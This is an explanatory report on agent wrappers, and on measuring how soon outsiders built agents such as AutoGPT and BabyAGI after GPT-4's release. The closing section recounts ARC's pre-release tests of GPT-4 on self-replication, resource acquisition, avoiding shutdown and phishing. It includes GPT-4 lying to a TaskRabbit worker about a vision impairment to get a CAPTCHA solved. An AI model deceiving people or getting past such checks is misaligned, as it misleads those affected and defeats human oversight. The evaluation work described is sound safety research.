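# The time lag between frontier model releases and the agents outsiders build on them, 2023 to 2026

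## What a wrapper adds to a model

A large language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train these models and sell access to them. Most people use one through a chat window, but the same models also power AI agents, which carry out a task over many steps. An agent might look for the fault in a computer program, edit the code, run it, and try again if the fault is still there. Turning a model into an agent takes ordinary software that calls the model repeatedly and connects it to memory, tools or other programs. Engineers call this software a wrapper, a scaffold or a harness.

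Both the company that made a model (the first party) and anyone else who builds on it (a third party) can write wrappers, and third parties can be quick. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. By 19 April the *List of Autonomous LLM Agent Projects* (2023), one enthusiast's running notes, had an entry for AutoGPT, a third-party wrapper that had GPT-4 work toward a goal without further prompting. The lag between a frontier model (one of the most capable of its day) and the agents outsiders build on it is the time from the model's release until wrappers like AutoGPT appear.

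### Text in, text out

A wrapper connects to a model through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. In the simplest case, the request and the reply are both text. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* gives a minimal example in which a program sends "Hello, Claude" to Claude, Anthropic's model, and receives "Hello!" along with a count of the tokens used, 12 for input and 6 for output. Tokens are short pieces of text, often a word or part of a word, that the system splits text into before the model processes it. Many current models also accept images as input.

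The model keeps nothing from one call to the next. OpenAI's guide *Conversation state* calls each request "independent and stateless". In its example, a knock-knock joke, a program has to send all the earlier lines to get the next one: the knock, the "Who's there?" attributed to the model, and the answer "Orange". Anthropic adds that the earlier replies in such a transcript need not have come from Claude, because the programmer can make them up. The outside software therefore keeps the conversation as a document, edits it, and sends it again in full with each call.

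Both companies now offer to store that document on their own servers. Anthropic has a trial version that drops a conversation five minutes after the last request, and OpenAI stores responses for 30 days by default. This saves the programmer some work but doesn't give the model a memory, and OpenAI still bills for all the earlier text in a chain of responses at every call. The text must also fit in the context window, which is the maximum number of tokens a single request can use for input and output combined. For the August 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, the limit is 128,000 tokens.

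When OpenAI announced its first tools for ChatGPT in March 2023, it wrote that a language model can only emit text out of the box. The text may contain useful instructions, but something else has to follow them (*ChatGPT plugins*, 2023).

### The loop

The smallest useful wrapper supplies that something else. In pseudocode it looks like this:

```
history = instructions + task
repeat:
    reply = ask_model(history)
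    command = find_command_in(reply)
    if there is no command: stop
    result = run(command)
    history = history + reply + result
```

Suppose the task is to count the photographs in a folder, and the instructions tell the model to write one shell command at a time (a shell is a program that runs typed commands). The model's first reply contains a command that lists the files in the folder. The wrapper finds the command in the text, runs it, and adds the list of files to the history. The model then receives the task, its first reply and the list, and answers, "There are 14 photographs." This reply contains no command, so the wrapper stops.

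A program of this kind is an autonomy loop. It feeds the model's output, and whatever that output caused, back to the model as its next input. A person supplies only the first input, rather than every input as in a chat window.

Commercial agents have the same core. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes how OpenAI's own coding agent, Codex, queries the model, carries out any action the model requests, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again, until a reply contains only a message for the user. A single user request can set off hundreds of such actions. Much of the engineering in Codex deals with the length of the history, because every call sends all of it. If the first call contains *s* tokens and each step adds *k* more, *n* calls send a total of *ns* + *kn*(*n* − 1)/2 tokens, which grows with the square of the number of steps. With 1,000 tokens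 at the start and 500 more per step, a hundred calls send nearly 2.6 million tokens, about 50,000 of them in the last call. Bolin explains two remedies. Servers can reuse earlier computation when a new prompt begins with exactly the same text as the last one, so that the computation needed to run the model grows roughly linearly. And once the history passes a set length, Codex replaces it with a shorter version, which engineers call compaction.

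A builder can start without any of this engineering. The agent class in mini-swe-agent, a third-party wrapper for programming tasks, is about 100 lines of Python, according to *mini-swe-agent*, the project's page on the Python package index PyPI. The wrapper gives the model only a shell. According to *Notes on mini-swe-agent* (2025), it also did not use the features that companies provide for connecting models to tools. It searched the model's plain text for commands, as the pseudocode above does. This method only requires a model that takes in and returns text, as every model sold through an API does from its first day.

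A wrapper keeps the history outside the model, so it can work with more than one model. For example, mini-swe-agent's developers tried switching at random between OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Sonnet 4, and claim on PyPI that the mixture performed better. The wrapper is also used to compare models. SWE-bench, a benchmark that tests whether AI systems can fix faults reported on the code-sharing site GitHub, has a separate leaderboard on which every model runs in mini-swe-agent, so that differences in score come from the models. Any test of a model on this kind of work needs some wrapper, and the best a tester can do is keep it small and use the same one for every model.

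### Tools, memory and the screen

A tool is anything outside the model that a wrapper can operate for it. LangChain, an early third-party toolkit for building agents, defined tools very broadly. The *List of Autonomous LLM Agent Projects* summarizes a LangChain tool as something that takes a string of text and returns another, so a search engine, a database or a second language model can be a tool.

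Wrappers usually connect models to tools through tool calls. The wrapper sends the model the task and a description of each available tool, including its name, what it does and what information it needs. To call a tool, the model includes a structured request in its reply, with the tool's name and the details filled in, such as a weather service and the name of a city. The wrapper reads the request, contacts the weather service and puts the forecast into the model's next input. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states that the model "never runs anything on its own" and never receives the tool's code. The company advises programmers to use tool calls instead of the text-searching method because a fixed format is less likely to be misread.

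The customer's own software usually runs the tools a model calls. For web search and some other tools, Anthropic runs the whole loop on its servers, and the customer receives only the outcome. For others, including a shell and a text editor, Anthropic publishes a standard description and the customer runs the tool. Anthropic has trained Claude on thousands of successful runs with exactly these descriptions, and reports that Claude uses them more reliably than homemade equivalents. So a model can learn part of the skill of using a wrapper in training, and a first party can provide that training before release.

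Stored memory uses the same method. The wrapper keeps text outside the model and lets the model request pieces of it. Some wrappers store existing documents. The retrieval plugin that OpenAI published in 2023 searched a person's or company's files and added the best matches to the conversation. Others store text that the model writes. Anthropic's *Memory tool* gives Claude a folder of notes that it can list, open, create, change and delete through tool calls, which the customer's software carries out. In Anthropic's example, a user wants help with a customer-service ticket. Claude requests the list of files and opens one containing the firm's guidelines, which adds them to its input. It then offers to help write the reply and asks for the details of the ticket. A new session the following week starts with an empty history but can read the same notes. Compaction cannot do this, since it only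 shortens a history that the program is still sending. Anthropic's software also adds an instruction that the context window might reset at any moment, so that Claude records its progress as it goes.

A wrapper can let a model control a screen instead of a shell. The model has no direct connection to the computer, so the wrapper sends it a screenshot, the model replies with an action and a position, and the wrapper moves the mouse or presses the keys. Anthropic's *Computer use tool* offers 17 such actions, including scrolling, dragging and zooming in on small text. In its example task, saving a picture of a cat to the desktop, one of Claude's replies contains a left click at the point 512 pixels across and 742 down, followed by a request for a new screenshot to show what the click did. If the wrapper shrinks its screenshots to save space, it must also scale the coordinates back up, or clicks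 will land in the wrong place.

A wrapper with access to a screen can operate programs that have no API, because it needs only what a human user would see. This approach is fragile, however. Anthropic warns that Claude sometimes assumes an action succeeded without checking, and that text on a web page can override the user's instructions (prompt injection). Anthropic's sample loop stops after ten rounds by default to prevent endless runs and growing bills.

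### Capability and affordance

If a person asks a model in a chat window for a shell command that deletes every log file more than thirty days old, the model will write one, but no files are deleted unless the person runs it. The person may notice that the command points to the wrong folder and discard it. Given the same request in the loop above, the same model may write an identical command, but the wrapper runs it and the files are deleted.

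Writing a correct command is a capability of the model, while having a way to run it is an affordance, which the model's surroundings provide regardless of its ability. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, defines affordances as the "environmental resources and opportunities for affecting the world" available to an AI system. It separates these from permissions, which govern how the system may use its affordances. Codex, for example, has a shell, which is an affordance, and its wrapper sets permissions by specifying which folders the model may change and when it must ask the user before running a command. Documents in this field use these terms differently. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025), a framework for governing agents, counts running code as a capability and treats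 the system's tools and design as its affordances.

The line between capability and affordance can also blur in practice. A loop lets a model receive the error message from a failed command and try again, so the same model may finish a task in a wrapper that it would fail in a single reply. Whether the wrapper adds a capability or exposes one the model already had is partly a matter of definition, but the consequence for testing is the same. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026), an analysis of catastrophic failures, points out that tools can change how a deployed system performs without changing the model's parameters, and it recommends that evaluations take account of the tools and support available in use. It adds that more tools do not always mean more harm, since some are useless for a given task and others help people monitor the system. It also notes that access can widen after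 deployment, so the limits on the first day are weak evidence about later ones.

### Why the delay matters

When OpenAI connected ChatGPT to outside services in March 2023, it appealed to iterative deployment, the practice of releasing AI systems in steps so that a company can fix the problems it sees at one step before taking the next. The first plugins went to a small group from a waiting list. OpenAI's web browser could fetch pages but not submit forms, and its code-running tool had no internet access. Testers had found that plugins without safeguards could send fraudulent e-mail, and OpenAI cited such findings as a reason to widen access gradually. In the same announcement, OpenAI acknowledged that many developers were experimenting with similar ideas. Those developers did not have to adopt OpenAI's limits on browsing or code in their own wrappers.

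Outsiders may soon build agents on a model that its developer tested only as a chatbot, and the developer's tests then no longer describe how the model is being used. If outsiders need a year to build a working agent, the developer has that year to watch how people use the model and to study and test it as an agent. If they need two weeks, then from the third week the model is running commands on other people's machines under conditions the developer never examined. The delay can fall almost to nothing when the wrapper is older than the model. Bolin notes that users can point Codex at any service that follows OpenAI's interface, and a wrapper as simple as mini-swe-agent needs little more than the new model's name. In that case the chatbot tests are out of date on the day of release, and the developer would have to test the model inside a wrapper before release to learn how it behaves there.

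## Choosing the dates and cases to measure

Measuring the lag between GPT-4 and AutoGPT requires a date for GPT-4's release and a date when outsiders had AutoGPT, and there are several reasonable choices for each. The procedure is to choose one definition of each date, apply both definitions to every model, and fix the list of models before finding out how quickly anyone built on them.

### When a model comes out

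OpenAI announced GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, but people gained access to it at different times. ChatGPT Plus subscribers could use it the same day. Developers had to join a waitlist for API access, and OpenAI gave priority to people who contributed evals, which are tests of a model's performance. A few companies did not have to wait. Fortune (2023) reported on launch day that GPT-4 would go into the products of OpenAI's partners, including the payments firm Stripe, the education site Khan Academy and the language-learning app Duolingo.

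OpenAI opened the GPT-4 API to all paying customers on 6 July 2023, 114 days after announcing the model, according to ITPro's *GPT-4 API is now generally available to paying customers* (2023). By then "millions of developers" had asked for access, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4 API general availability*. A paying customer was anyone who had made one successful payment, according to *GPT-4 API general availability and deprecation of older models* on OpenAI's forum. OpenAI expected to admit everyone else by the end of July, and planned to raise the limits on how fast customers could call the model only after that. Those limits matter a good deal to a program that may call the model hundreds of times for one task.

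The announcement is the easiest starting point because it is public and has a single date, but it doesn't by itself give developers a model to build on. If a company announces a model in March and opens it to outsiders in June, a lag counted from March includes three months when no outsider could have written a working wrapper.

The first limited preview is closer to the moment when some outsider could begin, but companies seldom publish that date, and they choose which firms get a preview. A partner with a product ready on launch day has a lag of zero from the announcement, but only because it had a head start of unknown length. A preview may also be of little use to builders. Microsoft launched its Bing chatbot, which ran on an early version of GPT-4, on 7 February 2023. The public could therefore use a form of the model for five weeks before OpenAI announced it, but only through a search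 engine's chat window.

A wrapper needs API access, so the API date is in principle the most natural starting point. With a waitlist, developers get access on different dates, which often only they know. In late March, Chen (2023) shared on Twitter another developer's description of a program that gave a model an objective and had it write, reorder and carry out its own list of tasks. The developer replied to Chen that the program ran only on GPT-3, for lack of access to GPT-4. Without that reply, many readers would have taken it for a GPT-4 agent built within two weeks of the release.

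General availability is the date from which anyone can build on a model, so it is the best indicator of when large numbers of people could run it as an agent. But the first agents may already exist by then, which makes the lag negative. A negative lag is a valid result, and it means that a small group had working agents before most developers could call the model.

The choice of start date matters most when comparing models from different years. Suppose outsiders publish a wrapper 16 days after the announcement of one model in 2023, and 16 days after the announcement of another in 2026. The first model reaches general availability 114 days after its announcement, and the second reaches it the same day. The lag from announcement is 16 days in both years, but the lag from general availability rises from minus 98 days to 16. Outsiders would appear to have become much slower, although only the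 company's release policy changed. The best practice is to count from the announcement, report the lag from general availability beside it, and never mix the two in one series.

### When outsiders have an agent

Four events can serve as the stop: the author creates the wrapper's code repository (the online folder that holds a project's code and its history), strangers can run a first version, large numbers of people use it, or it works reliably. With *R* for the model's release date, the first three give three lags, and a comparison with the model's own developer gives a fourth quantity:

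```
repository lag          = C − R
publication lag         = P − R
uptake lag              = U − R
lead over the developer = D − P

R = the model's release, by the chosen start
C = creation of the wrapper's public code repository
P = first version of the wrapper that strangers could run
U = first day of wide use, by a threshold stated in advance
D = release of the company's own equivalent feature
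```

All of these are in days. If outsiders publish a wrapper on 1 May and the company releases its own equivalent on 10 June, the outsiders' lead is 40 days. If the company was first, the lead is negative. The lead does not depend on the model's release date, so disagreement about which date to use for the model cannot change it. The company's feature raises the same problem, though, because it also has an announcement, a preview and a general release. The lead also depends on what counts as equivalent. In the month AutoGPT was released, OpenAI announced ChatGPT plugins, which gave the model tools but still required a person to type each prompt. Whether AutoGPT had any lead therefore depends on whether a set of tools without an autonomy loop counts as its equivalent.

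Reliable use is the hardest endpoint to assign a date to, because it requires a task, a success rate that counts as reliable, and repeated tests. The elicitation lag is the time until some wrapper gets close to the best a model can do on a task, so it depends on test scores rather than software release dates.

For AutoGPT, the dates that can be established give these results:

| Event | Date in 2023 | Days from announcement (14 March) | Days from general availability (6 July) |
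|---|---|---|---|
| Richards creates the repository | 16 March | 2 | −112 |
| Public release | 30 March | 16 | −98 |
| More than 33,000 GitHub stars | 12 April | 29 | −85 |
| 49,200 stars | 14 April | 31 | −83 |
| 100,000 stars | 21 April | 38 | −76 |
| Version 0.4.4, with GPT-4 as the default again | 11 July | 119 | 5 |

GitHub users give stars to bookmark repositories they like. The public release came 98 days before general availability. Moving the start date to general availability shifts every row by 114 days, so the gap between the repository and the release remains 14 days.

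### What a repository's dates can prove

The repository's creation is the best documented of these events. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software that copies its data from GitHub, puts it at 09:21 UTC on 16 March 2023. Toran Bruce Richards, a video game developer, first kept the project under his own account as Entrepreneur-GPT, then as Auto-GPT, and later moved it to the account of his company, Significant Gravitas. These changes did not affect the creation date, because GitHub attaches it to the repository rather than the name. A search for the first mention of "AutoGPT" would give a later date.

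An automatic search can still pick up the wrong field. The same index entry contains a second creation date, 26 September 2024, which seems to be the day the index added the project to one of its lists. A program that collected that date would give AutoGPT a repository lag of a year and a half.

Researchers also can't tell from the creation date what the repository contained at the time. A developer can create an empty repository on the day of a model's release and fill it a month later, or work in private for a year and make the repository public once a suitable model arrives. In the second case, the creation date is far too early. GitHub's list of event types includes one for a private repository becoming public, but according to the 2024 version of GitHub's *REST API endpoints for events*, the event feed covered only the past 90 days. To find out when a repository from 2023 became public,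 a researcher needs a copy of the feed saved at the time, an archived web page, or a dated post that links to the code.

The *Auto-GPT* entry in Know Your Meme, an encyclopedia of internet culture, reproduces a Twitter thread that Richards began on 16 March, in which he links to "the public Github repo" where he was building the program. If the public could already download and run AutoGPT then, its publication lag is 2 days, not 16. Know Your Meme dates the first version's release to 16 March, while Tech Newsday's *Significant Gravitas launches Auto-GPT* (2023) gives 30 March.

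The program Richards published in mid-March was probably not yet an agent in the full sense. He wrote that he would carry out simple tasks for it himself, refuse larger ones such as making a website's homepage, and "simply be its body", so a person did much of what a wrapper's tools would do. A similar craze, HustleGPT, had started a day earlier. On 15 March, New Statesman (2023) recounts, Jackson Greathouse Fall announced that he had asked GPT-4 to start a business with $100, and others copied him. Twelve days later Fall had followed the model's instructions to launch a website and hire two freelancers. Richards named Fall as an inspiration. HustleGPT has a lag of one day if any arrangement that puts a model's decisions into effect counts as an agent, but if a wrapper must be software, it doesn't qualify and has no lag to measure.

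By 30 March the program had changed. Brevis Research's *AutoGPT* (2026), an anonymous compilation of posts and archived pages, quotes Richards's message of that day, which told readers they could now give the AI any task and invited them to try it from the repository. An anonymous source is weak evidence on its own, but this one agrees with the press on the date. The invitation is also a good sign that outsiders could run the program. So 16 days is the better figure for the publication lag, with 2 days as the lower bound. Running the code as it stood on 16 March would test this, though not conclusively, because programmers can set the dates on their own changes to the code.

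Screenshots also need care, because they can show material from different dates. Know Your Meme's screenshot of Richards's thread includes a preview of the repository with 14,000 stars. Richards wrote in the thread that he had hardly any Twitter followers, and Know Your Meme reports that few people noticed the project before late March, so the preview must date from weeks after the posts around it.

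### Stars and what they count

Uptake is hard to observe directly because outsiders don't know how many people run a program on their own machines, so GitHub stars are the usual substitute. Stars are public, and GitHub's feed records the time of each one (as a WatchEvent, because starring used to be called watching), so a saved copy of the feed would show the day a repository received its 10,000th star.

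But starring a project takes one click and doesn't require installing anything. Sequoia Capital, a venture capital firm, reported that AutoGPT passed 100,000 stars on 21 April 2023. That put it ahead of the programming language Go, the Kubernetes system for running software across many servers, and Node.js, which runs much of the web's server code. Few people would claim that AutoGPT had more users than any of those. The same article describes agents that repeated one task in a loop or got stuck after inventing a step. On this evidence, AutoGPT had an uptake lag of 38 days by the star measure, and there is no date for reliable use.

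Stars also follow publicity. According to Brevis Research, Richards's demonstration on 30 March drew about 40,000 views, while his post two days later saying the program could write and run its own code drew 4.2 million. On 2 April the well-known AI researcher Andrej Karpathy shared the second post, and by the next day AutoGPT was the top trending repository on GitHub. If Karpathy had not seen the post, the uptake lag might have been weeks longer with the same model and wrapper.

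The choice of star threshold affects both the measured lag and which projects count as successes. AutoGPT's lag was at most 29 days for 33,000 stars and at most 31 days for 49,200. BabyAGI, another third-party autonomy loop from that spring, had 12,000 stars when Sequoia wrote about it and had already inspired a long list of other projects. It would count as a success at a threshold of 10,000 stars but not at 100,000. If more people use GitHub each year, repositories will also reach a fixed threshold sooner, so uptake will seem to speed up even if interest in agents has not changed.

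A star count can also reset to zero. GitHub's *Setting repository visibility* warns that making a public repository private erases its stars, and one version of the page states that going from private to public also erases them permanently. A wrapper that its author hid for a week and then reopened therefore appears to have taken off later than it did. For these reasons, stars are best used to date public attention. Where a project has records of downloads or outside contributors, those belong beside the stars. Brevis Research's archived copy of AutoGPT's page from 14 April lists 110 contributors, far fewer than the 49,200 stars, but those people had at least worked with the code.

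### Wrappers that are older than the model

Outsiders can add a new model to a wrapper they already have, as mini-swe-agent allows, instead of starting a new wrapper.

AutoGPT appeared before GPT-4 was generally available, and many of its users in the spring of 2023 had no access to the model and had to run the program on the older GPT-3.5. According to the release notes for AutoGPT version 0.4.4, users had eagerly awaited GPT-4, and it was now the default for the program's more demanding work "once again". That version is dated 11 July in a copy of the AutoGPT code, five days after general availability. The lag for this one wrapper and model is therefore 16 days if measured from GPT-4's release to AutoGPT's first appearance, minus 98 days if measured from general availability to that first appearance, and 5 days if measured from general availability to version 0.4.4.

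The 5 days also depend on the project's release schedule, not only on effort. The project released a new version every one to two weeks that summer, on 28 June, 11 July, 17 July and 28 July. A model that became available on a random day would have waited several days for the next version even if adding it took an hour. A new default also does not mean that everyone used it. A notice in the Auto-GPT code warned that GPT-4 cost about 20 times as much as GPT-3.5 and explained how to keep to the cheaper model.

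Commercial wrappers work the same way. Kilo Code, an AI assistant that works inside a programmer's editor, announced support for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in the release notes for version 4.14.4. The company describes its product as a single interface to many models. Its repository predates GPT-4.1, so the repository lag is negative and doesn't measure how quickly outsiders reacted. The release date of the first version that could call the new model is more useful.

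A company that wants to know when its model will be running commands on strangers' computers should count an old wrapper's switch to a new model, since the user still gets an agent. These switches should be left out when measuring how quickly outsiders invent new kinds of agent. A single series would mix routine software maintenance with invention, and the average lag would fall as more wrappers appeared. Recording the two separately is safer, with the date of the first compatible version as the publication date for an old wrapper.

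### Choosing the cases

Even with accurate dates, averaging the lags of famous wrappers biases the result toward short lags. AutoGPT is an attractive example because so many people noticed it, and they noticed it partly because it was early. A wrapper that appeared seven months after its model and found 300 users gets little press coverage, so it is likely to be left out.

A larger problem is that a list of wrappers omits the models nobody wrapped, which can make the median lag too short even when every date is correct. Suppose outsiders build an agent on four of ten models after 20 days, on three after 200 days, and never on the other three. The median lag for the seven wrapped models is 20 days. If the other three are included as "never", the middle of the list falls among the slow cases and the median is 200 days.

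Recent models bring a further bias. A model released 30 days before the count either has a lag of 30 days or less or has no measurable lag yet. If the researcher leaves out the models with no measurable lag, the latest year will always look fast, because its slow cases haven't happened yet. For example, anyone who measured uptake by 100,000 stars on 1 April 2023 would have had no lag to record for AutoGPT, whose lag turned out to be 38 days.

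Statisticians who study survival after medical treatment have the same difficulty with patients who are still alive when a trial ends, and they use a method called the Kaplan–Meier estimator. Suppose outsiders wrapped three models after 10, 20 and 40 days, and two newer models are still unwrapped at 15 and 30 days old. At each lag, the method divides the models that stayed unwrapped by all the models still under observation, and multiplies the results together:

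```
day 10:  5 models under observation, 1 wrapped   4/5        = 0.80 still unwrapped
day 20:  3 models under observation, 1 wrapped   0.80 × 2/3 = 0.53
day 40:  1 model under observation,  1 wrapped   0.53 × 0/1 = 0
```

The share of unwrapped models first drops below half on day 40, so the estimated median is 40 days, compared with 20 days for the three known lags alone. The method assumes that newer models will turn out like older ones, but a study of trends needs to test that assumption. Researchers therefore have to apply the method separately to each period's models, and with only a handful of models per year, the estimates will be rough.

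The simplest protection against all three biases is to fix the list of releases first and look for wrappers afterwards. A workable rule would have five steps:

1. List every model that a named group of companies sold through an API and presented as its most capable at the time, between two dates. Take the list from the companies' own announcements, and close it at least 180 days before the count.
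2. Record the announcement and the date of general availability for each model, whether or not anyone built on it.
3. For each model and each kind of added power (an autonomy loop, running code, controlling a screen, running all the time), search the same sources for the same amount of time. Enter the earliest wrapper that strangers could run with that model, or "none within 180 days".
4. Mark each wrapper as new or as an older one that added the model.
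5. Report the median, counting "none" as longer than 180 days, and the share of models that outsiders wrapped within 30 days.

The 180-day window leaves out the newest models, which matter most to a company deciding on a release. The 30-day share can be computed for those models once they are 30 days old. AutoGPT would be listed as one row for GPT-4, at 16 days after the announcement, if the search found nothing earlier.

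Such a rule misses wrappers that nobody published. Firms build agents for their own use, and a person who wants one for fraud has good reason to keep the code private. Developers may also have deleted other projects. A lag measured from public records is therefore an upper bound on the real delay, because the first working agent may have come earlier.

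## AutoGPT and BabyAGI: autonomy and memory added to GPT-4

AutoGPT reached the public 16 days after OpenAI announced GPT-4. BabyAGI, a much smaller program by the investor Yohei Nakajima, followed three days later. Both programs called a model repeatedly to pursue a goal and stored earlier results outside the model. Their developers added this autonomy in days or weeks. However, users who described their results reported little finished work.

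### How AutoGPT worked

AutoGPT sent the model one long prompt in a loop. A software developer with the username stevenic copied out this prompt and ran it by hand through GPT-4 in *Dissecting Auto-GPT's prompt*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum. The prompt starts with the agent's name and role, followed by a numbered list of goals. In his test, the agent was an AI that writes stories, and its only goal was to write a short story about flowers.

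After the goals come the constraints. The model's short-term memory holds about 4,000 words, so it should save anything important to a file, and it can't ask the user for help. Next is a list of 20 commands, including ones for searching Google, reading web pages, handling files, running a Python program, generating an image and sending a tweet. Four of the commands manage helper agents, which are separate conversations with the cheaper GPT-3.5. The prompt ends with advice, such as to take as few steps as possible because every command has a cost, and with a fixed format for the reply:

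```
thoughts:  text, reasoning, plan, criticism, speak
command:   name, args
```

The "text" is the model's current thought, "reasoning" is the argument for it, "plan" is a short list of next steps, "criticism" covers what might go wrong, and "speak" is a summary for the user. Only the command has any effect outside the model. AutoGPT reads the command's name and details (the "args"), carries it out, adds the result to the history, and asks the model for the next command. The first call has no history, so AutoGPT uses the words "I was created" instead, according to Maarten Grootendorst's illustrated guide to the program.

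Models don't always follow a format, and one misplaced quotation mark can make a reply unreadable to a program. When that happened, AutoGPT's code tried to repair the text, then tried reading only the text between the outermost brackets, and as a last resort asked a GPT model to correct it. Tool calls later reduced this problem.

Stevenic's story about flowers is an example of the cycle. In its first reply, GPT-4 planned to research flowers, think of ideas, write and edit the story, make a cover image, and tweet the result to the user. The command in that reply was a Google search for the meanings of flowers. With the search results in its prompt, the model started a helper agent to suggest stories, but left the results out of the helper's instructions. Later it had eight scored ideas, and instead of choosing the one with the highest score, it wrote a Python program to find it. The command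 it used sends the code to a model for assessment instead of running it, so the answer could only be a guess. Stevenic replaced this step with a command for making a choice, which saved a model call.

The user had asked for a story and hadn't mentioned Twitter. By default, AutoGPT would have paused before sending the tweet, because the user had to authorise each action by typing "NEXT COMMAND". Users could also approve a set number of steps in advance, or turn on continuous mode, which removed the approval step. The developers warned in AutoGPT's README, and again in later documentation, that continuous mode might run forever or take actions the user would not normally authorise.

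Most people first used AutoGPT in a mode that was only partly autonomous. The model chose each step, but a person could reject it. Adding one word to the start command switched it to continuous mode, in which it was a fully autonomous loop.

### Memory outside the model

A program that runs for hours can't keep sending the model its whole history, because the history eventually exceeds the context window. According to LangChain's *Autonomous Agents & Agent Simulations*, earlier LangChain agents sent the model the full list of their steps at every call. AutoGPT instead saved the steps and retrieved the ones that seemed relevant.

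This kind of retrieval uses embeddings. An embedding model turns a piece of text into a long list of numbers (a vector), so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. A vector database stores them and finds the ones closest to a new vector. A common measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between two vectors *a* and *b*:

```
similarity(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)
```

Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers or more, but two are enough for an example. Suppose the current step has the vector (0.9, 0.1), and the database holds two memories, (0.8, 0.2) and (0.1, 0.9). Their similarities to the current step are 0.99 and 0.22, so the wrapper retrieves the first memory and adds its text to the prompt. The model then receives only a small, relevant part of its past.

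By 9 April, AutoGPT's instructions included signing up for Pinecone, a commercial vector database. An apparently older copy of the README lists long-term memory as a feature but requires only an OpenAI key. The vector database therefore seems to have been added after AutoGPT's first release. If so, the lags from GPT-4's release differ, at 16 days for the autonomous loop and at most 26 for the database.

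It is doubtful that the database helped. Stevenic found that AutoGPT put each reply into the prompt twice, once from the stored memory and once from the recent conversation, which wasted space and money. He worked through a whole task without finding a need for long-term memory. *The Anatomy of Autonomy*, an article in the AI engineering newsletter Latent Space, questions why people were using Pinecone to store about ten things. A short task fits in the context window, and AutoGPT rarely stayed on task long enough to need more.

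### BabyAGI's task list

BabyAGI keeps its plan outside the model, in a list of tasks. LangChain's developers considered this its main innovation, because AutoGPT plans only one action ahead. They had seen agents forget the original objective after a few steps and suspected that a written list would help, though they called their evidence anecdotal.

The user sets an objective and a first task. The program then repeats these steps:

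```
task    = first item on the list
context = search_store(related earlier results)
result  = ask_model(objective + context + task)         # execution
save result in the store
new     = ask_model(objective + result + task + list)   # creation
list    = ask_model(objective + list + new)             # prioritisation
```

Each of the three "agents" in descriptions of BabyAGI is a call to a language model with different instructions. The vector store, originally Pinecone, supplies results from earlier rounds to the execution prompt.

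Suppose the objective is to organise a school book sale and the first task is to make a plan. The store is empty, so the execution prompt contains only the objective and the task. The model outputs a list of what the school needs (a hall, a date and donated books), and BabyAGI saves this text. The creation prompt then contains the objective, the result, the finished task and the list of remaining tasks, which is empty. The model returns three new tasks: choose a date, ask for the hall, and write a letter to parents. The prioritisation prompt is an instruction to put these tasks in a sensible order, and the model moves the request for the hall to the top because the date depends on it.

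In the second round, BabyAGI takes "ask for the hall" from the list and retrieves the plan from the store. The model may then output, "The hall is free on Saturday 13 May." Nobody has asked the school or booked the hall, because the execution step only produces text. BabyAGI saves the sentence as a result anyway. Given the creation prompt, the model adds a task to advertise the sale for 13 May, and a few rounds later the program has written a letter inviting parents to it.

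LangChain's *BabyAGI User Guide* says the program can "generate and pretend to execute tasks". Later versions could give the execution step real tools, such as web search. The loop prompts the model for more tasks after every result, so it runs until the user stops it or the money for model calls runs out. Each round takes three calls.

### Why a few weeks were enough

Nakajima, a partner at the venture capital firm Untapped Capital, described his program on 28 March 2023, 14 days after the GPT-4 announcement. He released the code on 2 April, so BabyAGI's publication lag was 19 days. According to Latent Space, he started from Fall's HustleGPT prompt and told the model to start and grow a mobile AI startup. The released version was cut down from his original to 105 lines of code, or 140 with comments and blank lines. AutoGPT had about 7,300 lines by mid-April.

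The coding was quick, partly because a language model did much of it. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On AutoGPT* reports that Nakajima had GPT-4 write the code. *Agentized LLMs will change the alignment landscape*, a post on the forum LessWrong from that spring, estimates that the work took about three days.

Most of the ideas already existed. In October 2022, Yao and colleagues proposed ReAct ("reasoning and acting"), a loop in which the model writes a thought before each action and the wrapper returns the action's output as an observation. AutoGPT's thoughts and command follow this pattern closely, with an added plan and self-criticism. LangChain had already packaged the ReAct loop for programmers, along with tools and simple forms of memory, and several companies sold vector databases.

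Sources disagree about whether the two programs used LangChain. Fortune (2023) reported on 15 April that AutoGPT connected GPT-4 to LangChain and Pinecone, while Latent Space writes that neither program used LangChain. Nakajima's first description named LangChain, and Latent Space notes that he added it and later removed it. The programs probably used the same methods as LangChain without depending on it.

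Neither author had to train a model, and training one usually takes much longer than writing a wrapper. In early 2023, Schick and colleagues had proposed Toolformer, a method of training a model to use tools. Latent Space remarks that Toolformer seemed less popular than ReAct, which requires only a prompt.

But if the parts were available by the end of 2022, GPT-4's effect on the timing is unclear. E2B's *A simple framework for managing tasks using AI*, a directory entry for BabyAGI, lists GPT-3.5-turbo as the default model. The developer who told Chen in late March that his program ran only on GPT-3 was describing the same kind of task loop. GPT-4 probably improved the results, and the excitement around it certainly brought attention to them. BabyAGI's 19-day interval is still correct, but it is weaker evidence that GPT-4 made the program possible, since outsiders could have built something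 similar on an older model months earlier.

### What OpenAI tried before release

OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, a report on the model's risks that accompanied its release, shows that GPT-4 had been tested as an agent before AutoGPT and BabyAGI. Before the release, OpenAI gave the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research nonprofit, access to early versions of the model. ARC connected them to a read-execute-print loop, a program that reads a command, runs it and returns the output. This let GPT-4 run code, write out its reasoning and delegate work to copies of itself.

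ARC investigated whether such a program, running on a cloud server with a little money and an account for a language model API, could earn more money, set up copies of itself and make itself more robust. It also tested smaller tasks, including carrying out a phishing attack on a particular person and installing an open-source language model on a new server. ARC found the versions it tested ineffective at replicating themselves, acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown.

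The best-known episode involved TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs. In OpenAI's account, the model asked a worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs. The worker asked whether it was a robot. The model replied that it had a vision impairment, and the worker provided the CAPTCHA solution.

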